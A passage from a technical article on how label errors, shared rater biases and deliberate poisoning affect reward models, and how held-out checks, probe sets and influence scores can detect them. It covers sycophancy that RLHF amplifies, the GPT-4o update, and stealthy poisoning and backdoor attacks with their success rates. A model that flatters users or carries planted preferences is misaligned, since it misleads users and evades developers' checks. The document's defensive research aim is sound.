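*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) deliberately builds the same ceiling into training. The method is a variant of direct preference optimisation that guards against up to a share ρ of labels being reversed in use. In ordinary training, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin widens, but the TPO loss is lowest at a margin of ln[(1 − ρ)/ρ]. Narrow margins are therefore weak evidence of bad labels unless the reference model was trained the same way.

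The ranking guarantee covers only responses that raters compared directly. Suppose that, for one prompt, A's true score is 3.2 above C's, D's is 1.5 above C's, and B's is 1.5 above D's. B is then 3.0 above C, slightly worse than A. If the training data contain comparisons of only those three pairs and 20% of labels flip, the model learns margins of 1.25, 0.80 and 0.80. B now appears to be 1.60 above C and ranks above A, because flips shrink one wide margin more than two narrow ones. This can't happen when raters compare every pair of responses equally often, because the fitted scores then follow the order of each response's total wins, which flips don't change.

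### Why accuracy falls when data are limited

The table assumes unlimited data. Suppose instead that all careful raters prefer A on some type of pair, but the training set has only five labels for it and the model learns the majority label. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, the majority is wrong 6% of the time. At 40%, this rises to 32%, and reducing it to about 2% would take roughly 100 labels.

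When a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the lead of correct labels over incorrect ones shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size, but the random scatter around it does not shrink. The number of labels needed therefore grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives the same growth rate, up to logarithmic factors, for direct preference optimisation and related methods.

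They also found that accuracy withstands more reversed labels when the model can easily tell the two kinds of example apart. They measured this ease as the distance between the model's average internal representations of each kind. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements written to reveal a model's attitudes, with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed. One set of statements concerned willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that never communicate, and the other concerned a desire to remove safety precautions. The distance was 18.3 for the first set and 5.1 for the second, and accuracy on the first set withstood a higher share of reversed labels.

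The effect of flipped labels also depends on the model. On both sets, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had the largest distances and was affected least by flips, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest distances and was affected most. The same faulty labels could therefore do little harm to one model but noticeably lower another's accuracy, which is another reason to train the reference model from the same starting point.

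Labels can also be uninformative without being mistaken, when raters are almost evenly split. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* with 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the true preference probability with a value drawn from 0.4 to 0.6 in 10% to 80% of the comparisons, then tested the models on uncontaminated data. Labels drawn this way are close to coin tosses, so about half are right, and contaminating 80% of the comparisons is roughly equivalent to flipping 40% of the labels. As the contaminated share rose, the models' regret (the reward lost by choosing the response a model ranks first instead of the best one) increased and varied more from run to run.

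More data does seem to help in practice, even when the noise is heavy. In the 2026 paper *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, researchers drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend they had found with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. They suggest that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

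### Experiments that flip training labels

Wu measured how little random label errors change a reward model's accuracy. Wu swapped the labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human judgements on chatbot answers, then trained small reward models on the result and scored them on 8,552 test pairs with untouched labels. The last column shows how often McNemar's test, the paired test from the previous section, distinguished a model trained on swapped labels from one trained on the original labels.

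| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Detected by the paired test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

The average margin was far more sensitive. In this model, which has 86 million parameters, it halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, compared with about 33% in a model with two billion parameters. The formula for p′ predicts halving at 19% to 25%, depending on how strongly raters agree, so one result falls below the predicted range and the other above it.

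This experiment left the test labels unaltered, but Wu estimates that 10–15% of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong before any were swapped. Random errors in test labels shrink a measured fall by the same factor of 1 − 2ε, so if 12.5% of the test labels were wrong, the measured fall of 0.9 points would correspond to a true fall of about 1.2.

Wu also found that the model was both confident and correct on 39% of test pairs without swaps, but on almost none at 50% swaps. Confident mistakes did not become more common. Random errors seem to make a model unsure rather than confidently wrong, which helps distinguish them from a shared bias.

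The distinction isn't perfect, because the models relied more on length as the labels became less informative. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Even the model trained with half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about quality, tended to score longer responses higher. A length bias in a reward model therefore doesn't prove that its raters preferred long answers.

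*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that random label errors harm accuracy more on some kinds of question than on others. When the researchers randomised 25%, 50% or 75% of the training labels, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% without noise to 80.4%, 75.7% and 72.2% respectively. With 75% randomised, accuracy was still 87.2% on ordinary chat but only 54.8% on difficult chat questions, which is close to guessing. The researchers must have replaced labels at random instead of reversing them, because randomising all of them gave accuracy near chance, whereas reversing them all would have produced a model that ranks most pairs backwards.

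Jian and Yang had better control over their test labels. They asked a small Llama model to complete the opening words of short emotional texts, scored the completions with a formula that mixed anger and fear, and paired the best completion for each prompt with the worst. The formula defined the intended preference, so the labels were correct by construction. They then reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels and left the validation and test labels unchanged. They chose the reversed pairs either at random or from those with the widest margins, where the right answer is clearest.

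Accuracy fell as the share of reversed labels rose, for every training method tested. With random flips, rDPO did best; it corrects its loss for a known rate of random errors. TPO generally did better than ordinary direct preference optimisation. With flips aimed at the pairs with the widest margins, another robust method, Dr.DPO, did well at low rates and TPO did best at high ones. A method that withstands random errors may cope less well with targeted ones, so a team that tests its training only with random flips could overestimate how well it handles label errors.

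Earlier work had already made the type of error a variable. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, generated labels for simulated walking robots in three faulty ways:

- Stochastic labels were most likely to be wrong when the two clips were about equally good.
- Myopic labels gave too much weight to the end of each clip.
- Irrational labels were wrong on the pairs with the largest true difference.

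The R³M study compared each resulting policy's performance with that of a policy trained on the true reward. For one robot, ordinary training reached 94% of that performance when irrational errors affected about 6% of pairs, 84% at 12.5%, and 9% at 25%. R³M gives each pair its own correction to the margin and penalises corrections so that most stay at zero. It did better than ordinary training in almost every setting. For language models, the study flipped labels at random in dialogue and summarisation data, and policies trained with R³M again did better, as judged by Claude 3. The study did not report accuracy on clean preference pairs, so it isn't known how much of this damage a held-out check would have detected.

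It is also unclear which pairs do the most harm when their labels are wrong. The irrational flips were very damaging, yet Wu found the opposite pattern in chat data. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the widest margins changed 23% of the model's rankings and random swaps changed 20%, while swapping the 30% with the narrowest margins changed 40%. The two experiments differ in almost everything else, including how they measured damage, but both show that the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much wrong labels will harm the model.

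### When raters share a bias

The rule that the learned ranking stays correct while the error rate ε is below one half applies separately to each kind of pair. If only 2% of all labels are wrong, but 70% are wrong on pairs where one response flatters the user, the model learns to prefer flattery on those pairs. Collecting more labels from the same raters makes the model more confident in that preference.

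A small addition to the Bradley–Terry formula shows how this works. Let q be a response's quality, f how strongly it shows some feature such as flattery, and b the raters' weakness for that feature. They prefer A to B with probability

σ(q_A − q_B + b(f_A − f_B)).

Suppose a frank answer is better than a flattering one by 0.5, the flattering answer has f = 1, the frank one has f = 0, and b = 0.8. The raters then favour the flattering answer 57% of the time. A model that fits these labels perfectly learns a score of q + bf, so it gives the worse answer the higher score. When neither response flatters, the bias term is zero and doesn't make the model's predictions any worse.

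There is evidence that raters have shared biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which responses that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that developers often don't think to include flattery in the criteria they give labellers. It describes long-windedness and formatting habits as easier to detect and correct in training.

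*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured raters' preferences in 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, the raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A model trained on these pairs could learn to favor structure and jargon as a shortcut, though the labels aren't necessarily wrong, since a list is often clearer.

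To separate the shortcut from quality, the researchers used a language model to rewrite responses so that one feature became stronger and the rest stayed much the same. They then rewrote each result to undo the change, so that both responses in a pair had been rewritten and shared any side effects. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure.

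The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated response fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a general test, stayed about the same, so its score barely reflected a bias of this size.

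### Share times fall

The reason is simple arithmetic. If a bias affects a share s of the validation pairs and lowers accuracy on them by d points, overall accuracy falls by

s × d.

If 2% of pairs are affected and accuracy on them falls by 50 points, the overall score falls by one point. In a set of 2,000 pairs, 40 would be affected, and the reference model might rank 36 of them correctly while the new model ranks 16. According to the table in the previous section, reliably detecting a one-point fall takes about 7,800 pairs if the models disagree on 10% of them. If the 40 affected pairs are scored as a separate stratum, the same fault appears as 20 losses and no gains, which would happen by chance about once in a million comparisons.

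The stratum has to contain enough pairs, and a random sample of 500 everyday pairs would contain only about ten affected ones. Evaluators can deliberately add more, as long as they weight each stratum by its share of ordinary use when they compute the overall score. Otherwise the extra pairs would make a rare fault look common.

The effects of a bias can also cancel out within a stratum. For example, in a stratum of pairs with large length differences, the longer response might really be better in 60% of pairs. A model with a new bias towards length might gain 4 points on those pairs and lose 6 on the other 40%, so the stratum's overall change would be 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0. Splitting the stratum by whether the longer response is better would reveal the bias.

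The two kinds of error therefore call for different readings of the results. Narrower margins across most strata, with the worst losses on hard pairs, suggest random errors or simply less effective training. Confident mistakes in one stratum, all favouring the same feature, suggest a shared bias. (Deliberately planted labels can produce the second pattern as well.)

Even a one-point fall can matter, because training a policy can magnify the bias behind it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Under light training, a policy becomes more likely to endorse users' false beliefs if the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavier training, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can be enough.

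The effect can be large even when the preference is slight. Suppose raters choose the flattering response 55% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering response by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, according to the formula for the best policy in the first section. If the starting model flattered 10% of the time, the trained policy would flatter 45% of the time. This example simplifies by assuming that all flattering responses get one score and all frank ones another, but it shows why a rare fault should have its own stratum.

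### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update mentioned earlier is the best-documented case of such a bias reaching the public. OpenAI's post-training combined several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers, and the relative weight of each shaped the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI, the update made several changes, including adding a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and was also meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

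Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

OpenAI released the update despite some expert testers' doubts because it had favourable results from the offline evaluations, which included tests of behaviour, and from the A/B tests (the trial with a small number of users). The experts' hands-on testing did not explicitly check for flattery, and some of the experts were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the checks before release.

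The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, fuelling anger and reinforcing other negative emotions. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

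OpenAI's account doesn't describe a comparison against clean preference pairs. To catch this fault, such a check would have needed a separate group of prompts in which users share a weak plan, a grievance or a false belief, each with a flattering response and a franker, better one of similar length. It would also have needed pairs in which the user is right and agreement is the better answer, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would have passed. If the two versions disagreed on 20% of these pairs, about 630 would have been enough to detect a five-point fall reliably.

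The check would have had to cover the combined reward, with all the changes in place. Suppose the old reward scored a frank answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each reduced that margin by 0.6. Either change alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the ranking is still correct, but both together make it −0.2, and the flattering answer ranks higher. Testing the changes one at a time would have shown no loss of accuracy on this pair, although the smaller margin would have been some warning.

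The labels would have been the hardest part. Thumbs-up ratings couldn't have been used because they were a likely source of the bias, and ordinary raters might not have done much better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, most raters chose the more sycophantic response in about half of the matched pairs. The labellers would have needed written instructions for judging which answer served the user better. OpenAI could have based these on its existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy.

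## Can deliberate poisoning pass the check?

Someone who tampers with feedback usually wants one narrow behaviour, such as praise for a brand. Damaging the model's other preferences would work against that aim, because developers are unlikely to release a model that ranks ordinary answers badly. Each extra altered label also takes more work and raises the risk of discovery. An attacker therefore has good reason to leave ordinary preferences alone, and a validation set drawn from ordinary traffic mostly tests those preferences.

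Even if poisoning completely reverses the model's preferences on one pair in a thousand, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points under the share-times-fall rule. A bias shared by raters can be just as hard to detect, but an attacker can also choose a topic that evaluators are unlikely to have treated as a separate stratum.

Researchers who study these attacks use the same check to judge how well an attack hides. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call an attack stealthy if it doesn't significantly lower test accuracy. They add that even a fall of more than 10 points may not arouse suspicion, because low accuracy can look like ordinary disagreement about preferences. That explanation is much less convincing when evaluators have a reference model trained on trusted labels for the same prompts, since honest disagreement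 lowers both models' scores.

### A planted preference with no loss of accuracy

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest measurement in *Best-of-Venom*. They added planted preference pairs to two public datasets, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (44,000 training pairs) and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP; 349,000 pairs based on votes for Reddit answers). In each attack, the planted pairs favoured responses that were either positive or negative about one of six targets: Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees or Shell. Combining the datasets, targets and tones gave 24 attacks.

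The planted pairs made up 4.6% of HH-RLHF and 1% of SHP. A language model wrote the planted responses by adapting the originally preferred ones, so the two versions read much alike. One reply about avoiding wrinkles repeated the original advice on protecting the skin and then praised Coca-Cola for preventing thirst.

The researchers compared the poisoned reward models with models trained on the original data:

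| | HH-RLHF, original | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, original | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pairs | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Planted response preferred to the originally preferred one | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |

The figures for poisoned models are averages over 12 attacks. Accuracy on clean pairs didn't fall on either dataset, although the models had learned to prefer planted responses to good ones, a comparison they never saw in training. With half as many planted pairs in HH-RLHF, the models still preferred the planted response 86.2% of the time, and their accuracy on clean pairs was 71.9%.

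The poisoned models had similar accuracy on HH-RLHF, ranging from 71.0% to 72.8%, so the average does not hide a large fall in any one model. The test set has about 2,300 pairs, too few to reliably detect a fall of less than about 1.9 points if the models disagree on 10% of the pairs.

On SHP, 11 of the 12 poisoned models scored within 0.4 points of the clean one. The other, which favoured criticism of Planned Parenthood, scored a point lower. The SHP test set has 18,000 pairs, so this drop might be statistically significant, though the pairs come from only 2,100 prompts. But this was one of the attacks that failed to change the final policy, so if the check had flagged the model, it would have caught one of the least harmful ones.

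An ordinary random split could make the poisoned model look better than the clean one. About 4% of the held-out pairs from the poisoned HH-RLHF would be planted. From the published results, I estimate that the poisoned models match about 84% of the planted labels and the clean model about 52%. The poisoned model would therefore score more than a percentage point higher on the split.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies with a method called best-of-N. For each prompt, the policy generated 32 responses, and the researchers trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. They did this three times. The policy's initial training data also contained planted responses, so the attacker had influenced both the policy and the reward model.

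In the attack promoting Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, the share of replies that mentioned the drink favourably was 8% before the first round, then rose to 56%, 97% and 99.9%. An attack counted as successful if the share kept rising and reached at least 10%, and 18 of the 24 attacks did. All six attempts to plant praise in HH-RLHF ended above 99%. On SHP, four of the six ended above 93%, but the Coca-Cola attack reached only 6%. Criticism was harder to plant, with a highest result of 75%, and five of the 12 attempts ended at 3% or less.

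An attack's success depended largely on how often the policy produced the planted content before best-of-N training. Every attack that started above 5.3% succeeded. At 5.3%, 32 independent responses have an 82% chance of including at least one with the planted content for the reward model to pick. In the attempt to plant criticism of Pfizer in HH-RLHF, the rate started at 0.6%, which gives a chance of only 18%, and it was still 0.6% after three rounds. That reward model preferred planted responses 77% of the time, so it was faulty even though the fault hardly affected this policy.

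### Faults that need a cue

An attacker can also plant a preference that appears only when the prompt contains a cue, such as a particular word. Security researchers call this a backdoor. A validation set that doesn't contain the cue can't reveal the fault, however many pairs it has, and random sampling is unlikely to include a rare cue. If a phrase occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a set of 2,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of containing it.

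*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests a reward model from earlier work by Rando and Tramèr that was trained on data with 10% poisoned examples. The poisoned model correctly ranked 73.9% of 2,312 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. Three models without a known backdoor ranked between 53.0% and 63.8% correctly, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the poisoned one. Adding one meaningless word to the prompt reversed 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct choices. The models differ in design and training, and the poisoned one may have learned from data more like the test pairs, so these results don't show that poisoning raises accuracy.

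A broader benchmark, RewardBench 2, doesn't identify the poisoned model either. The poisoned model scored poorly, at 41.8%, but a model trained specifically for safety scored lower, at 27.8%. The other two models scored 83.0% and 87.0%.

Much less poisoned data may be enough. *SAFER* (2025), a study of what reward models learn about safety, reports that earlier researchers planted harmful backdoors through direct preference optimisation by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data.

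The cue can leave traces inside the model. In the 2026 tests, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, and trained a detector on those features. It distinguished HH-RLHF pairs with the cue from pairs without it 92.7% of the time. A detector using the raw internal activity did so 54.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers had to know the cue already, because they trained the detector on examples that contained it.

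*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a way to search for an unknown cue by training the poisoned language model to propose candidates. A candidate earns a high reward if adding it to prompts in a test collection makes the model produce a specified kind of bad response to most of them, and long candidates earn less. Evaluators therefore have to specify the bad behaviour and assume that the cue is short and works on most prompts. They could miss a cue that works only on questions about pensions, for example.

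### Flipped labels and correct labels

An attacker who can't add pairs may be able to reverse existing labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 30,000 question-answer pairs that people had judged for harmlessness. They chose the response that a clean reward model had scored lowest and tried to raise its score. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or at most about 90, was enough to make it outscore the other responses every time, and test accuracy barely changed. They ran the experiment only once because of the cost. In simulated robot control, the attack succeeded between just over 50% and about 90% of the time when 10% of the labels were flipped, so the vulnerability depends heavily on the data.

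Later work has looked for the fewest label flips that achieve a given result. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from a poisoned dataset and finds another that produces the same reward function with fewer flips. The validation score depends only on the reward function, so it would be the same for both datasets and can't show how many labels someone flipped.

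*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) works out the minimum number of flips an attacker needs. It studies direct preference optimisation with a simplified policy, in which each response's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features.

Their result rests on a property visible in the earlier meeting example. The correct and reversed labels there push in opposite directions with strengths of 0.18 and 0.82, so a flip changes the push by 1. If the model later becomes 95% confident, the strengths are 0.05 and 0.95, and the change is still 1. The effect of each flip is therefore the same throughout training, and

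number of flips ≥ G / (2β),

where β is the constant from direct preference optimisation and G measures how strongly the clean data would pull the model away from the attacker's target. If β is 0.1 and G is 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips.

Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. Such a guarantee would be useful because it doesn't depend on having the right validation pairs. But it applies to one specified target, and it doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, where the effect of a flip generally changes during training.

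Some recent attacks leave every label correct. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. They made changes that people would not easily notice to the images in a small share of the preference pairs, and left the prompts, responses and labels alone. In one experiment, altering 2% of the pairs led a model to call red traffic lights green in 98% of test images. Reversing labels instead was only slightly more effective, at 98.5%.

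The poisoning did little harm to the model's other abilities. It identified green lights correctly 97.2% of the time, compared with 90.2% for a model trained without altered images. Its scores on two general tests of answering questions about images fell by less than a point. An audit of the training labels would have found nothing wrong. But the fault appears on ordinary photographs, without any cue, so a few dozen validation pairs showing red lights would have exposed it.

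*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes a similar attack on reward models for image generators. The planted pairs pass common data filters, which keep pairs with a clear preference, well-written text and varied content. The study assumes that the attacker has access to the people who label the data, but describes this as unverified. It is unclear how often attackers could do this in practice.

### Finding what ordinary pairs miss

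A probe set consists of pairs written to test for one suspected fault, as in Baumgärtner and colleagues' comparison of planted responses with the originally preferred ones. Such sets can be small once evaluators know what to suspect. By the sample-size formula given earlier, fewer than 20 pairs would reliably detect the average shift on HH-RLHF, and about 45 would be enough on SHP if the two models disagreed on 35% of the pairs.

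The reference model matters here too, because a high rate of preferring the planted response wouldn't prove poisoning by itself. The clean SHP model already preferred it 64.7% of the time. A new bias towards long answers could also produce a false alarm, since the planted response was longer in about 77% of the HH-RLHF pairs. Evaluators should match the two responses for length where they can.

A team with no particular suspicion could write probes for many possible targets. With 500 names and two tones, it would have 1,000 probe sets, and each would need a p-value of 0.005% or less to pass the Bonferroni correction. To detect a shift as small as the one on SHP, each set would need about 130 pairs instead of 45. The plan is feasible because a language model could write the 130,000 pairs. However, the list of targets still has to include the attacker's target or something close to it.

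A checker may be able to detect poisoning by testing a target similar to the attacker's. Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola or Merck for Pfizer. The poisoned models still preferred the altered responses to the originally preferred ones 63.8% of the time on HH-RLHF and 75.4% on SHP. The study gives no matching figures for the clean models, which preferred responses naming the real targets 22.2% and 64.7% of the time. A probe about Pepsi would therefore probably have aroused suspicion on HH-RLHF, but perhaps not on SHP, where the gap is smaller.

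Stratified sampling only requires choosing the right topic. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied an attack on a broad topic, hate speech, which appeared in 25% of the 6,192 pairs in their dataset. They imagined training software that secretly reverses its users' labels on those pairs. Reversing all of those labels lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. An ordinary validation set of reasonable size could detect either drop.

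When the software reversed only a quarter of the hate-speech labels, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the first reward model and 1.0 point for the second. Language models trained on the first reward model still produced noticeably different outputs. At 20% disagreement, detecting the 1.0-point fall would take about 15,700 ordinary pairs. If that fall comes entirely from hate speech, accuracy on hate-speech pairs drops by about four points, and roughly 1,000 of those pairs would be enough to detect it. The simulated software found its targets with a topic classifier, and evaluators can use the same kind of tool to build their strata. For a target as narrow as one soft-drink brand, though, even a stratum about soft drinks might contain too few relevant pairs.

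Teams that can't guess the topic can train separate reward models on data from different suppliers and look for pairs where the models disagree. They need to know which supplier provided each pair, and at least one supplier has to be free of the attacker's influence.

There is some evidence that this would work. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned policy's responses. Few of the selected responses mentioned the target until most of the available responses did. They suggest taking the reward model's data and the policy's initial training data from different sources, so that an attacker with access to one source controls only one of the two models.

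Honest suppliers also differ, so disagreements are most suspicious when they cluster around one name or phrase. The models also have to score text that triggers the fault. The suspect supplier's own prompts are a good place to start, because a model normally learns to react to a name or phrase from training data that contain it.

Evaluators can also look for responses with unusually high scores. The simplest way is to generate many responses to each prompt, sort them by score and read the ones at the top. Evaluators don't have to name a target beforehand, but the generator has to produce a bad response and the readers have to recognise it. Undeserved praise for Coca-Cola in advice about wrinkles is much easier to spot than a slightly slanted account of a political dispute.

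Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, used the reward model to guide a search for responses it scores wrongly. To find bad responses with high scores, they started with a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad responses. At each step they chose among its likely next words, favouring those that raised the score. A similar search, starting from a well-trained model, looked for good responses with low scores. The method doesn't require a list of suspected features, but it does require starting models that reliably write good or bad responses.

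The method found more good responses with wrongly low scores than two simpler methods. It did only about as well as they did at finding bad responses with wrongly high scores, which matter more when someone has planted a preference. These experiments looked for ordinary faults, and the method might do worse on planted ones. Reversing the planted pairs would teach the starting model to avoid the planted content, so the search could begin in the wrong place. The method also changes only the responses, so it would miss a fault that depends on a cue unless the prompts already contained that cue.

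## Can a clean set show which training labels are at fault?

When a held-out check detects drift, developers know that something in the new feedback changed the model, but not which labels caused the change. They can find out directly by leaving out one training pair at a time, retraining, and checking whether the model does better on the clean validation set. With 15,000 training pairs, that takes 15,000 training runs. Influence scores estimate each pair's effect from a single trained model.

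### How an influence score works

A gradient records how fast a loss changes as each of the model's parameters increases. At the end of training, the average gradient over the training pairs is zero, because no small change to the parameters would lower the training loss. Suppose pair i now gets a little extra weight, η. Its gradient gᵢ upsets the balance, and the parameters must shift by some amount Δθ to restore it:

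H Δθ + η gᵢ = 0, so Δθ = −η H⁻¹ gᵢ.

H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying the shift by g_val, the gradient of the validation loss, gives the change in that loss. Dividing by η gives the score:

influence of pair i = −g_valᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Giving a pair more weight would raise the validation loss if its score is positive and lower it if its score is negative, so pairs with positive scores are suspect.

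Take a reward model with one parameter, w, which it adds to the score of the longer response. It predicts that raters prefer the longer response with probability σ(w). If six of ten training labels favour the longer response, training sets σ(w) to 0.6. The gradient is then −0.4 for a label favouring the longer response and 0.6 for one favouring the shorter, and H is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose the shorter response is better in every validation pair, so g_val is 0.6. The scores are:

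- label favouring the longer response: −0.6 × (−0.4) / 0.24 = +1.0
- label favouring the shorter response: −0.6 × 0.6 / 0.24 = −1.5

Removing one of ten pairs changes its weight by −1/10, so dropping a label that favours the longer response should lower the validation loss by about 0.10. Retraining on the other nine pairs lowers the loss by 0.105.

When a model has several parameters, the Hessian also accounts for how much evidence the training data hold about each one. If length differs in every pair but flattery differs in only one pair in ten, the flattery parameter has about a tenth of the curvature, so the same gradient moves it about ten times as far. Gradient similarity, a simpler method, leaves out the Hessian and would miss this difference in evidence.

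In this example, all six labels favouring the longer response get the same score, even if some are correct. A larger model can partly separate them because it also has parameters that respond to accuracy and other merits.

### Tracing planted errors in HH-RLHF

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested these scores on reward models trained with 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. To create a length bias, they picked a random fifth of the pairs and made the longer response the preferred one, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. To create a sycophancy bias, they had two language models rate how flattering each response was, then reversed 4.17% of the labels, choosing pairs in which the preferred response was slightly less flattering.

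The validation sets contained only pairs in which raters had chosen against the suspected bias. The Concise set had 2,629 pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter response, and the Less Sycophantic set had 171 in which they had preferred the less flattering one. A bias toward long answers can't explain why a rater chose a short one, so these labels are more trustworthy than usual in that respect. But no expert relabelled the pairs, and they could still contain other mistakes.

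The researchers measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best alternative, which scored labels by how little confidence the reward model had in them, reached 0.616 for length and 0.585 for sycophancy.

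Even with an AUC of 0.80, a team would have a lot of checking to do. To catch 80% of the reversed length labels, it would have to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only one in seven flagged pairs would be a planted error. For sycophancy, it would have to flag about 7,800 pairs, and one in 16 would be a planted error. The scores are more useful for deciding which pairs to read first than for correcting labels automatically.

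The most convincing test used the original labels, with no planted errors. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged pairs without seeing the recorded preference. They compared the 100 most suspect pairs with 100 drawn at random:

| | Label judged wrong | Label judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
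| Sycophancy, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one suspect pair, a user asked whom to call when locked out of a car. The answer labeled as preferred was about getting a jump-start through an app, while the shorter, rejected answer suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance. But more than a third of the most suspect labels in each group were correct, so reversing all of them would have introduced new errors.

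The random samples matter because some pairs will always rank at the top, even if the data contain no bias. A third of the random labels also seemed wrong, which makes the sycophancy result look much less impressive.

### Why the targeted set worked better

Min and colleagues also computed scores with the full validation split of 6,121 pairs. These scores still detected the reversed length labels, but less well than scores from the Concise set, which has fewer than half as many pairs. Raters preferred the shorter response in 43% of the full split and the longer in 57%, so the two kinds of pair almost cancel and little of the length signal remains. In the one-parameter example, this mixture gives a g_val of 0.43 × 0.6 − 0.57 × 0.4, or about 0.03, compared with 0.6 when the shorter response is always better. A label favouring the longer response then scores about 0.05 instead of 1.0.

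When the clean set contained only pairs in which raters had preferred the longer response, the scores were worse than guessing at identifying the planted errors, with an AUC of 0.202. The errors were scored as helpful because they improved the model's predictions on those pairs.

A targeted set of about 50 pairs was enough for length and one of about 100 for sycophancy, and adding more pairs helped little. The set's resemblance to the training data mattered more than its size. When the researchers replaced the Concise set with 145 similar pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, the AUC for length fell from 0.80 to 0.620. That is hardly better than the confidence score, which needs no validation set.

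The main drawback is that someone has to suspect the bias before building the set, but testing another suspicion is quick. For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the researchers needed 11.1 hours to compute and compress the gradients, but only 92 seconds to calculate the scores afterwards. A team could therefore try sets for length, flattery, jargon and many other features in a day. A probe set that has exposed a planted preference, such as praise for a brand, could also be used to look for the training pairs that caused it, though the researchers did not test this.

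### How far to trust the scores

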